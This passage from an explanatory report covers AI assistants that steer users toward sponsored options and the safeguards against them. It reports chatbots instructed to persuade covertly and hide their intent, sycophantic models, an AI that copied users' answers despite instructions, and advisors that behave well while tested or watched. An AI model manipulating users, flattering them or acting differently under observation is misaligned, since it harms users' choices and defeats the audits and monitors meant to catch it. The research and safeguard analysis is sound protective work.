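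Some participants used a search page that put sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One version of the chatbot put sponsored books first but described all books neutrally. The researchers told the other three versions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. Some participants in these groups got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, while others used a chatbot told to hide what it was doing.

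Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
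| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, labels and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot, hidden intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. The reported standard errors suggest a true effect between a fall of about 12 points and a rise of about one. The comparison is also slightly weaker than a single randomised experiment, because the researchers tested the labeled chatbot two weeks after the unlabeled one. Even a 12-point fall would leave most of the chatbot's influence in place.

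Hiding its intent made the chatbot harder to catch but less persuasive. When persuading openly, models added caveats to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones, and often described the unsponsored books flatly. These two tactics were most strongly linked to success, which fits the earlier suggestion that an advisor could steer people by being selectively doubtful. Models told to hide their intent used both tactics less, but they still influenced people much more than putting sponsored books first did.

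Unlike the human advisors studied by Cain and colleagues, the models did not push harder when labels were present. They used almost the same tactics with and without labels, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship, which the labels were meant to warn users about, as a sign that a book was good or relevant.

It is harder to say whether the readers were worse off. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were as good as the others on average, and someone who saw the label could reasonably still want the book. Participants could also swap their book for $1, and people in the persuasion groups kept theirs about as often as people who used the search page. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence of real conviction. But only 30–39% of people in each group kept their book instead of taking the $1, even though the average price in the catalogue was $7.40, so many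 may not have cared much which book they got.

After explaining the experiment, the researchers offered participants the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen labels throughout. That group apparently learned something from the explanation that it hadn't learned from the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed which books had sponsors but didn't connect the sponsorship with the chatbot's arguments.

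### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a label marking content as AI-generated with a much fuller disclosure. They had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot argued for the policy with facts and evidence, and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. All participants learned that the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

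One group saw no further disclosure. Another saw an "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. The third saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. Before and after the chat, participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100:

| Disclosure | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
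| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

The study was large enough to rule out an effect of the AI label bigger than 3.7 points in either direction. Almost all participants (98%) recalled seeing the label, but 98–99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI, so it gave them almost no new information. Identity labels may matter more when people think they are talking to a person, as in the earlier example of a sales chatbot that sold less after disclosing that it was a chatbot.

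People who saw the instructions argued back more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. They didn't cut the conversation short, so hearing less of it doesn't explain why they were less persuaded.

However, people who change their minds less after a disclosure do not necessarily make better decisions. The chatbot argued about policy questions, which have no correct answer, and some of its evidence may have been good enough to justify a change of mind. Jaquiery's participants discounted good advice after a false warning that the advisor might mislead them. A disclosure could likewise make people resist accurate arguments as much as misleading ones.

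### Why the results differ

The three types of disclosure tested with chatbots gave people different information. The AI label identified the chatbot as an AI, which participants already knew. The "Sponsored" labels identified the promoted books but not the chatbot's tactics for selling them. Only the people who read the instructions learned how the chatbot would try to persuade them and that it would hide this.

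People also need to know which way to correct, but knowing this may not be enough. The judges in the coin experiment knew that their advisors wanted high estimates. In a related test that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the American population after seeing a suggestion that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer, and others that it came from someone who wanted an artificially low one. The students' answers still shifted toward the suggestions, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

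The students probably didn't know the American population well enough to work out how far to correct. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had an easier task because they were giving their own opinion of a policy and could keep the one they came with. Users who ask an assistant for help often have no firm opinion to keep. If someone who doesn't know which pension fund is best learns that the assistant favours one, they have reason to be suspicious but still don't know which fund to buy.

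Being able to judge the options isn't enough to protect people, either. The people choosing dice could see that one set of prizes was better, but many still took the worse die because of social pressure. The book buyers could judge what they liked to read, but they relied on descriptions the chatbot had written. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment with index funds, people could have calculated which fund was better, but telling them that the bank had an interest made no clear difference. They weren't told which fund the bank wanted them to choose.

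Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card comes close to this, since it quoted an order to conceal the chatbot's goal. A real company would probably write something much milder, such as that its assistant may highlight partner products. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of their disclosure worked, and they warn that people may stop noticing disclosures they see often.

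The chatbot in the study also had no information about what participants had read. A company that had to publish its chatbot's instructions could include a response for users who had read them, such as cheerfully admitting the sponsorship and then explaining why the product is still the best choice.

Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by repeating the index fund experiment with a fuller disclosure. They would tell one group that the bank had told the chatbot to recommend provider A, tell a second group only that the bank had an interest, and tell a third group nothing. Because one fund is better for each person, the results would show whether the disclosure helps people reject bad recommendations without making them reject good ones.

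### Aims that a disclosure leaves out

Disclosure may not protect users if the company writing it is dishonest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a company could misstate its chatbot's purpose, and argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. A company could also reveal a minor interest and conceal a larger one. For example, a shop might disclose that it earns commission on every laptop but not that its assistant favours the brand with the highest commission.

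If an assistant's aim came from training, the operator may have nothing to disclose. Publishing the system prompt would reveal a shop's instruction to favour a brand, but not a loyalty deliberately trained into the model or an aim that nobody chose. The operator could truthfully say it had given the assistant no such instruction, which might lead users to trust the assistant more.

Once notices are common, people may also treat the absence of one as reassurance. Suppose 10% of assistants slant their advice, and the operators of 60% of those assistants disclose this as the law requires. About 4% of the assistants without a notice would then slant their advice (0.04 / 0.94). Users would be right to worry less about assistants without a notice, but any slanted advice they got from one would come from an operator among the most willing to break the law, or from an assistant with aims its operator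 didn't know about.

### What European law requires

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act bear directly on assistants that steer people. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50, on transparency, has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed their AI label to test this approach. Fines for breaking the rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

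The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that this notice should help people avoid over-reliance and decide how far to trust what they read. One prominent notice before the first conversation will usually be enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including financial, legal and health advice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that reminding people they are talking to AI will do little to reduce a chatbot's influence if they already know.

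The guidelines go somewhat further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. These agents should disclose whom they are acting for, as well as the fact that they are AI. A customer negotiating with a shop's agent would then learn that it works for the shop, but not necessarily that it has instructions to push one brand. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

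Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

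An assistant that steers someone in serious debt towards a payday loan looks like a strong case for applying Article 5, but the sponsored books do not, because nobody suffered significant harm. Many cases fall between these, such as a pension recommendation that costs each of a million customers a little money. The Act's preamble says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, so a company could argue that its assistant was merely advertising.

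The ban applies to systems that aim to distort behaviour or have that effect, so it might cover an assistant that learned to manipulate users without its developer intending it. But a company could argue that such manipulation wasn't "purposeful".

Companies that comply with Article 50 can still break other laws. The Commission's guidelines mention the EU's consumer rules, which prohibit misleading statements and omissions about a product's main characteristics. These rules also require traders to disclose when someone has paid for a higher place in search results. If regulators applied the same principle to chatbots, companies would have to label sponsored recommendations. But in Salvi and colleagues' study, labels had little effect on what people chose.

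The Act's stricter requirements for high-risk systems won't fill this gap soon. They cover uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and lawmakers have postponed them until December 2027, according to the business federation FEDIL. Even then, they probably won't cover most assistants that recommend books, flights or savings accounts.

### Duties on professional advisors

Governments and professional bodies seldom rely on disclosure alone when human advisors have a strong conflict of interest. In the United States, investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests ahead of their own, and brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. Britain has banned commission on most new retail investment advice since the end of 2012, and EU rules stop financial advisors who call themselves independent from keeping commission.

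Sah, Loewenstein and Cain note that the American Medical Association's code requires doctors to disclose when they refer patients to a facility they partly own. American law also prohibits many such referrals for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer with a conflict of interest may need the client's informed consent in writing, and must refuse some cases even if the client agrees.

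Rules that remove an advisor's conflict of interest don't depend on clients' ability to correct for it. Robertson (2011) found that having an unbiased advisor was the strongest influence on how well laypeople decided, and that laypeople were poor judges of when they needed one. This counts against leaving users to choose between a free assistant with sponsors and a paid one without them.

These duties were written for people and firms in regulated professions, and they cover AI assistants unevenly. An American investment adviser still owes its clients a fiduciary duty when software gives the advice. The duty that a general assistant's provider owes a user who asks about a pension is less clear. In 1985, the US Supreme Court ruled that the publisher of an impersonal investment newsletter was not an investment adviser under federal law. A chatbot that knows the user's age, savings and debts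 is much more personal than a newsletter, but its provider may still say that it offers information and not advice.

### A duty of loyalty for AI assistants

Some legal scholars want to extend such duties to technology companies. Jack Balkin has argued that companies that collect people's data should be treated as "information fiduciaries", which owe those people duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty that would stop companies from using data or designing products against the interests of people who trust them. Such a duty would forbid the provider or operator of an AI assistant from steering users to benefit a sponsor at the users' expense.

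A legal duty to users would address several weaknesses of disclosure. Users wouldn't have to work out how far to discount the advice, and a company couldn't excuse a bad recommendation by pointing to a label. An assistant could also breach the duty while saying only true things, for example by praising a fund's low annual charge while omitting its exit fee. If the duty covered the assistant's behavior as well as its operator's intentions, developers would have a reason to look for aims the assistant acquired in training.

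Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, which may conflict with a duty to users when the company makes its money from advertising. They also worry that a duty to users would leave advertising business models largely intact. Banks and private clinics have shareholders too, and the law still limits how they may treat clients. But those limits work partly because regulators have specified payments and practices that firms must avoid.

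A strict duty could also make free assistants harder to fund. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest a compromise in which a company could sell advertising next to its assistant's advice but not inside it, because putting sponsored books first without arguing for them had little effect on what people chose. OpenAI says it does roughly this with ChatGPT. Salvi and colleagues propose separating recommendations from commercial aims, having independent auditors examine system prompts and behaviour, or restricting the persuasive techniques that shopping assistants may use.

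A duty of loyalty is also hard to define. Users may want an assistant to take their side in a quarrel when honest disagreement would serve them better. An assistant that always put its user first might help an employee inflate an expenses claim, so the duty would need limits that protect other people. When an employer provides the assistant, a worker who asks whether to file a complaint may want advice that the employer would prefer the assistant not to give.

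Competition might make a legal duty unnecessary, but only if users notice a disloyal assistant's bias and stop using it. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, argue that mandatory disclosure may not be needed when advisors compete for clients. However, only 15% of the people who used Salvi and colleagues' hidden-intent chatbot reported noticing any bias.

The duty would be hard to enforce for a similar reason. A company can defend almost any single recommendation as an honest judgment, so a regulator would need to see the assistant's instructions or many of its replies. Promising loyalty, or even instructing a model to be loyal, may not be enough. GPT-5.1 still recommended sponsored flights at very high rates when Wu and colleagues told it to consider only the customer's interests.

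If people trusted a legal duty to protect them, they might also rely more on every assistant, including those that broke the duty. Suppose the duty halved the share of decisions with slanted advice from 10% to 5%, but the extra trust meant that slanted advice changed 30% of those decisions instead of 20%. Bad choices would still fall from 20 to 15 per 1,000 decisions. They would rise only if the extra trust more than doubled the effect of slanted advice.

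## Checks on advice by users, organisations and developers

A duty of loyalty protects people only if somebody can tell when an assistant has broken it. Users, organisations and developers can all check advice without waiting for new laws. However, most trials of these checks used an AI that was sometimes wrong but had no aim of its own. Unlike an AI that makes honest mistakes, an advisor with a hidden aim can choose to mislead people where a check is weakest.

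### Answering before seeing the advice

People who see advice before thinking about a question tend to start from the advice. To counter this, they can write down their own answer, their main reason for it and how sure they are before consulting the assistant. If they later change their answer, they can see how much it changed and ask themselves what new reason they had for changing it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this along with two similar designs. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing, because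 they push people to think before accepting an answer. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, the results were:

| Design | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not clearly differ, so answering first may be no better than waiting. Across all the questions, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. These figures imply that on the three-quarters of questions the AI got right, forcing lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67%. People seem to have rejected some good advice as well as some bad advice.

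Ignoring good advice is a bigger problem when the advisor is very good. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw its assessment first, and others wrote their own before consulting it. Overall scores were similar (85% and 82%), but the doctors who wrote their own first scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors did with its help, so they had little to gain from resisting its advice.

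The doctors who answered first also pasted their answers into the chat. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering these answers, but it doesn't seem to have done so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't. This exploratory analysis suggests that users should keep their first answer out of the conversation. Otherwise the assistant may repeat their view, and they may mistake this for independent agreement.

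Reading other people's opinions before an AI's summary of them may also help. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries influenced people most when shown before users' reviews. When people had already read the reviews, the summary often didn't change their opinion.

A persuasive advisor can still sway people who have recorded their own answer first. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues had made their own estimates two weeks earlier but still moved about halfway towards the AI's figure (an average weight of 0.51), whether or not this made them more accurate. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, everyone had answered before the chat, yet many gave up correct answers they had felt sure of. Neither study had a group that skipped the first answer, so they can't show how much worse people would have done without it.

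### Prompts and warnings

Before people accept a fluent answer, an interface can also prompt them to question it, leave them to work out the conclusion themselves, or warn them about a particular message.

The evidence that asking people questions helps them check AI advice is weak. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. Those who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference between them and people who got no questions was not clear. In an analysis that adjusted for individual differences, however, their odds of a correct judgment were less than half those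 of people who got no questions.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to GPT-4o's advice with 400 people. One added a reminder to verify the advice, another highlighted the words the model was least sure of, and the third left out the final answer. Participants answered logic questions and estimated the number of objects in photographs, first alone and then with advice. The table covers cases where the advice differed from their first answer. For the estimates, it counts almost any move towards the advice as using it:

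| Task | Version | Used helpful advice | Resisted unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| Logic | Reminder | 71% | 56% |
| Logic | Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Logic | Answer left out | 58% | 63% |
| Estimates | Ordinary | 91% | 15% |
| Estimates | Reminder | 91% | 22% |
| Estimates | Uncertain words highlighted | 93% | 23% |
| Estimates | Answer left out | 67% | 43% |

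The reminder did best on the logic questions, where it was the only change that clearly improved the balance between using good advice and resisting bad advice. But each person answered only two questions of each type, and people may stop noticing a reminder that appears under every reply.

Leaving out the answer is worthwhile only if the advice is bad often enough. For the estimates, it increased resistance to unhelpful advice by 28 points and reduced the use of helpful advice by 24. If both mistakes are equally harmful, people gain only when more than 46% of the advice is unhelpful (24 / (24 + 28)). If following bad advice is five times as harmful as ignoring good advice, the threshold falls to about 15%. Such friction therefore makes more sense for choosing a pension than for choosing a restaurant.

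*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about a chatbot's attempts to manipulate people. The 150 participants used a chatbot running on GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten set points, it flattered them, favoured a brand, claimed to have had human experiences, raised a topic they hadn't asked about or encouraged something harmful. For example, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. For some participants, a separate AI model monitored the chat, and a cartoon dog barked when the model detected one of these tactics.

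People with no protection went along with the chatbot 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for people who got live warnings they could dismiss. Making people write a reply to each warning seemed to weaken the benefit, but the rate in that group (63.0%) did not differ clearly from either of the others. Briefing people on the tactics beforehand had no clear effect on the rate.

The warnings changed people's choices but did not lead them to report more manipulation. Across the whole study, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Participants overall flagged only 4% of the flattering messages, and they followed the suggestions in 77% of the flattering messages.

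Each group had roughly 30 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Some of the suggestions were harmless, so rejecting them was not always an improvement. The monitoring model used definitions that closely matched the chatbot's scripted tactics, and it might miss a calm, factually accurate argument for the worse of two index funds. Frequent warnings can also lose their effect. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research that found "alert fatigue" among physicians, and other research in which forcing people to think made them more inclined to follow automated advice.

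### Scoring advice against results

An organisation can learn much more from results than one user can, because it sees many more decisions. A busy company might collect enough results in a day to notice a modest drop in accuracy, while one user might need months. The organisation can log each question, the advice, the assistant's stated confidence and the final choice, then add the result later. Staff can then judge the assistant by its record instead of by how it sounds. Jones and colleagues found that people learned to distrust a bad AI advisor only when they saw the correct answers.

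An overall accuracy rate can hide exploitation. Suppose a company makes 990 purchases of £100 and ten of £50,000. Its assistant gives honest advice on all the small purchases but slanted advice on five of the large ones, adding £5,000 to the cost of each. The assistant has given good advice 99.5% of the time and cost the company £25,000. The company would be more likely to notice the exploitation if it scored advice by the money lost and compared results for products that benefit the assistant's provider with those for other products.

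Results are also missing for the options nobody chose. A company that rejects a supplier on the assistant's advice never learns how well that supplier would have done. To find out, it could go against the advice in a small random share of minor decisions, but some of those choices will turn out badly. Scoring is least useful for decisions such as pensions, where results take decades.

### Planting cases with known answers

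An organisation can check an assistant's advice before seeing how it turns out by mixing test cases with known right answers into its real requests. Suppose an assistant slants 5% of its recommendations about insurance. With 45 insurance test cases, the organisation has a 90% chance of seeing at least one slanted recommendation (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). It would then have to find out whether this was an honest mistake, perhaps by repeating the case with the insurers' names swapped.

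Organisations can also plant cases with bad advice to see whether staff notice it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced radiologists' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers wanted to measure the AI's influence rather than test a safeguard, but a hospital could use the same method in training to find out which staff need help.

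The experiment also shows why planted cases should continue after a trial period. An advisor with a hidden aim can behave well for ten cases and mislead people afterwards, so ten correct answers in a row don't rule one out, even though an AI that makes random errors 30% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. An advisor with a hidden aim can also behave well whenever a case looks artificial, so organisations should plant copies of old decisions that look like current ones. Preparing these cases takes experts' time, and somebody must make sure that deliberately wrong advice never reaches a real patient or customer.

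### Second opinions

A second advisor can reduce the effect of the first one's bias. Suppose an assistant overstates a car's value by 40 on average, and its random errors have a standard deviation of 10. A second assistant has random errors of the same size but no bias. If a buyer averages their estimates, the bias falls from 40 to 20. The gain disappears if the second assistant has the same sponsor, because averaging 40 and 40 gives 40:

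| Advice | Average bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| First assistant alone | 40 | 1,700 |
| Average with an independent, unbiased assistant | 20 | 450 |
| Average with an assistant that has the same sponsor but a different model | 40 | 1,650 |
| Average with an assistant that has the same sponsor and makes the same errors | 40 | 1,700 |

Two assistants that run on the same model may share a bias acquired in training, even if they have different sponsors. Users may not know that the assistants share a model, because their names can differ.

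An advisor that expects users to average its estimate with another assistant's can exaggerate twice as much. If it overstates the value by 80 and the other assistant is accurate, the average is still 40 too high. Taking the middle of three independent estimates protects users better. If two honest assistants say 98 and 104, the middle figure can't go above 104, however high the third estimate is. This protection fails if two of the three assistants have the same sponsor.

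In experiments, people have not combined second opinions this well. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had 428 people classify film reviews as positive or negative with an AI's help. Those who also saw another person's answer each time followed the AI less, both when it was wrong and when it was right, so their overall accuracy did not clearly change. They took disagreement as a reason to doubt the AI but could not tell which advisor was right. A second experiment with 516 people gave similar results, whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI.

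In a third experiment with 336 people, some could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked at least once followed fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second advisor usually agreed with the AI. Second opinions may therefore work better when people save them for doubtful cases, but saving them would not protect someone from an advisor they had no reason to doubt.

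Teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* had two AI advisors. When both gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with an average of 68%. But when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team missed the chance to correct it 64.5% of the time. A second assistant that agrees with the user can therefore cancel out good advice from the first. People should ask each assistant separately, without revealing their own answer or the other assistant's.

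### Advisors who argue against each other

Someone who hears only one side may not notice what an advisor has left out. A second advisor instructed to argue for the opposite conclusion has a reason to point out the omission. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI advisors or a discussion with one AI consultant. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the consultant. With the consultant, accuracy fell most among people whose views had matched mainstream science, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

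The consultant argued for one side, so a debate might have less of an advantage over a single advisor that tried to be balanced. A debater with the weaker case can also win by performing better. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment, planned for 400 people, on whether jargon, fallacies, long answers and anchoring shift judgments towards the side that uses them.

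A sponsor could also control what the debate is about. If a shop's two AI advisors argue over which of its own laptops to buy, neither has a reason to mention a better one from another shop. To prevent this, the user would have to choose the question, and preferably the advisors too.

### Matching wording to accuracy

Developers can make confidence a better cue by matching an assistant's wording to its measured accuracy. They would collect its answers on many subjects, group them by how sure they sound and check how often each group is right. If answers that begin "It's very likely" are right only 60% of the time, developers would train the assistant to use weaker wording for them. Well-placed hedges helped people in the joint task described earlier, but the researchers already knew which of the AI's contributions were wrong.

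Showing people an AI's probabilities may not be enough to help them judge when to rely on it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared ways of presenting an AI's answers, using questions on which it was right 60% of the time. On visual puzzles, showing the AI's probability for each option gave no clear gain over showing just its answer. On logic questions, people scored 47.0% with probabilities, 48.5% with just the answer and 72.5% with the AI's explanation. The explanations may have helped because people could check the logic. Each group had only 20 people, and even those shown explanations left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

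Highlighting a model's uncertain words has drawbacks as well. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, it made people think the advice was less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, their confidence also rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they handled it correctly. The highlighting was based on the probability the model assigned to each word, which is not the same as how often its answers are right.

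An assistant could also pass a calibration test and still exploit its users. Suppose it says it is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers, and it is right on 90% of the 980 ordinary ones but only 40% of the 20 that affect a sponsor. It is right 89% of the time overall, so it looks well calibrated. Developers would need to separately test the answers that affect the sponsor.

An assistant may be safer if it points out what matters and leaves the decision to the user. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this with a biased algorithm. When the algorithm recommended what to do, both clinicians and non-experts chose police help more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men. When it only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without it. This evidence is useful because the advice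 was slanted and not just unreliable. But an advisor with a hidden aim could still choose which features to flag, and users who want a recommendation may ask for one.

### Training against sycophancy

To reduce sycophancy, developers can ask a model the same question several times, changing only the opinion the user expresses, and reward it for giving the same answer each time. They can also have independent experts rate replies, so that training depends less on whether users liked them. Users rarely flagged flattery in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study, which suggests that developers can't rely on users to solve this problem. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also report that OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that excessively validated users' harmful or delusional statements.

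The main evidence for such training comes from the comparisons between more and less agreeable chatbots described earlier. A simple instruction may not be enough, since the AI used by Everett and colleagues seems to have copied doctors' diagnoses despite being told to work independently.

Less sycophantic assistants may lose customers, because people can prefer replies that affirm them. Developers could also overcorrect and produce an assistant that disagrees with users who are right. And removing sycophancy would not stop an advisor from exploiting trust it had earned through honest agreement.

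### Testing for manipulation before release

Before releasing an assistant, a developer can measure how it changes real people's choices by randomly assigning volunteers to the new assistant, an older one or no assistant. The volunteers would then make decisions in which one option is clearly better. Some groups would use the assistant as it normally runs, to show whether it steers people without being told to. Others would use a version told to promote the worse option, to show how much harm a dishonest operator could do. The developer should offer only harmless products and tell volunteers about the test afterwards.

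Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini show that a developer can run trials with thousands of people, and that counting manipulative replies is a poor substitute for such trials. But small effects are hard to detect. If 20% of people would normally choose a sponsored product, a trial needs about 6,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 22%, but fewer than 50 to detect a rise to 50%. A trial that detects strong manipulation could therefore easily miss a slight bias, and a two-percentage-point rise across ten million purchases would mean 200,000 extra sales for the sponsor.

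Trials with real people should be harder for a model to recognise than automated tests, but a model could still behave well until it detected an opportunity that the trial didn't include. An operator can also add a hidden instruction after release, so developers would have to repeat the tests on assistants in use. Trials only protect people if the developer is willing to delay a release when the results are bad.

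### Outside audits

An auditor looking for hidden aims in an assistant would start with its system prompt and the record of changes to it, then examine what the assistant's training rewarded and who could alter that training. To test behaviour, the auditor could ask the assistant questions that differ only in which company benefits and compare the replies.

Outsiders can run some of these checks without the developer's help. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), an audit of how AI systems describe controversies about their own makers and other companies, reports that some play down their own makers' controversies. The audit used AI models as judges, which might have had the same bias, but the researchers tested judges from seven companies and found no clear sign that any favoured their own company.

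Such an audit can reveal a slant but not where it came from. An auditor who can read the system prompt may find an instruction that explains it. Aims the model acquired in training are harder to find, because they may not be written down anywhere. Examining the model's internal activity may not reveal them either, as Wen and colleagues' failed attempt suggests.

A dishonest company could show the auditor one set of instructions and use another, so auditors should also make unannounced checks through ordinary accounts. Auditors will need access to confidential information, but users' conversations should stay private. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may have a conflict of interest.

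### Which safeguard suits which tendency

The table describes the evidence for each safeguard. "Honest but fallible only" means that the comparisons testing the safeguard used only advisors that made mistakes but had no aim of their own.

| Tendency | Safeguard | Strength of evidence | Advisors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from the advice | Record an answer first | Mixed: can reduce over-reliance but can waste good advice | Honest but fallible only |
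| Accepting fluent answers without thinking | Reflection prompts | Mixed: results vary with the prompt and task | Honest but fallible only |
| Going along with manipulation in a chat | Live warnings | Limited: a clear benefit in one small trial | Scripted to manipulate |
| Judging an advisor by how it sounds | Score advice against results | Moderate for feedback to individuals, indirect for organisations | Some instructed to argue for wrong answers |
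| Relaxing after a good start | Plant cases with known answers | Indirect: planted errors reveal over-reliance | Simulated, with planted errors |
| Depending on one advisor | Second opinion | Moderate for reducing over-reliance, but no clear gain in accuracy | Honest but fallible only |
| Hearing only one side | Opposing advisors | Promising: better than one consultant on COVID-19 claims | Assigned to argue a side |
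| Taking confidence as a sign of accuracy | Match wording to accuracy | Mixed: well-placed hedges help, percentages may not | Honest but fallible only |
| Deferring to recommendations | Flag relevant facts instead | Limited: worked in one study | Biased algorithm |
| Trusting an advisor that agrees | Train against sycophancy | Indirect: from comparing more and less agreeable chatbots | Sycophantic, without a hidden aim |
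| Yielding to one-sided persuasion | Test on people before release | Good for measuring strong influence, weak for small biases | Instructed to promote an option |
| Assuming the advisor has no other aim | Outside audit | Limited: can reveal slanted replies, but trained aims are harder to find | Existing AI systems |
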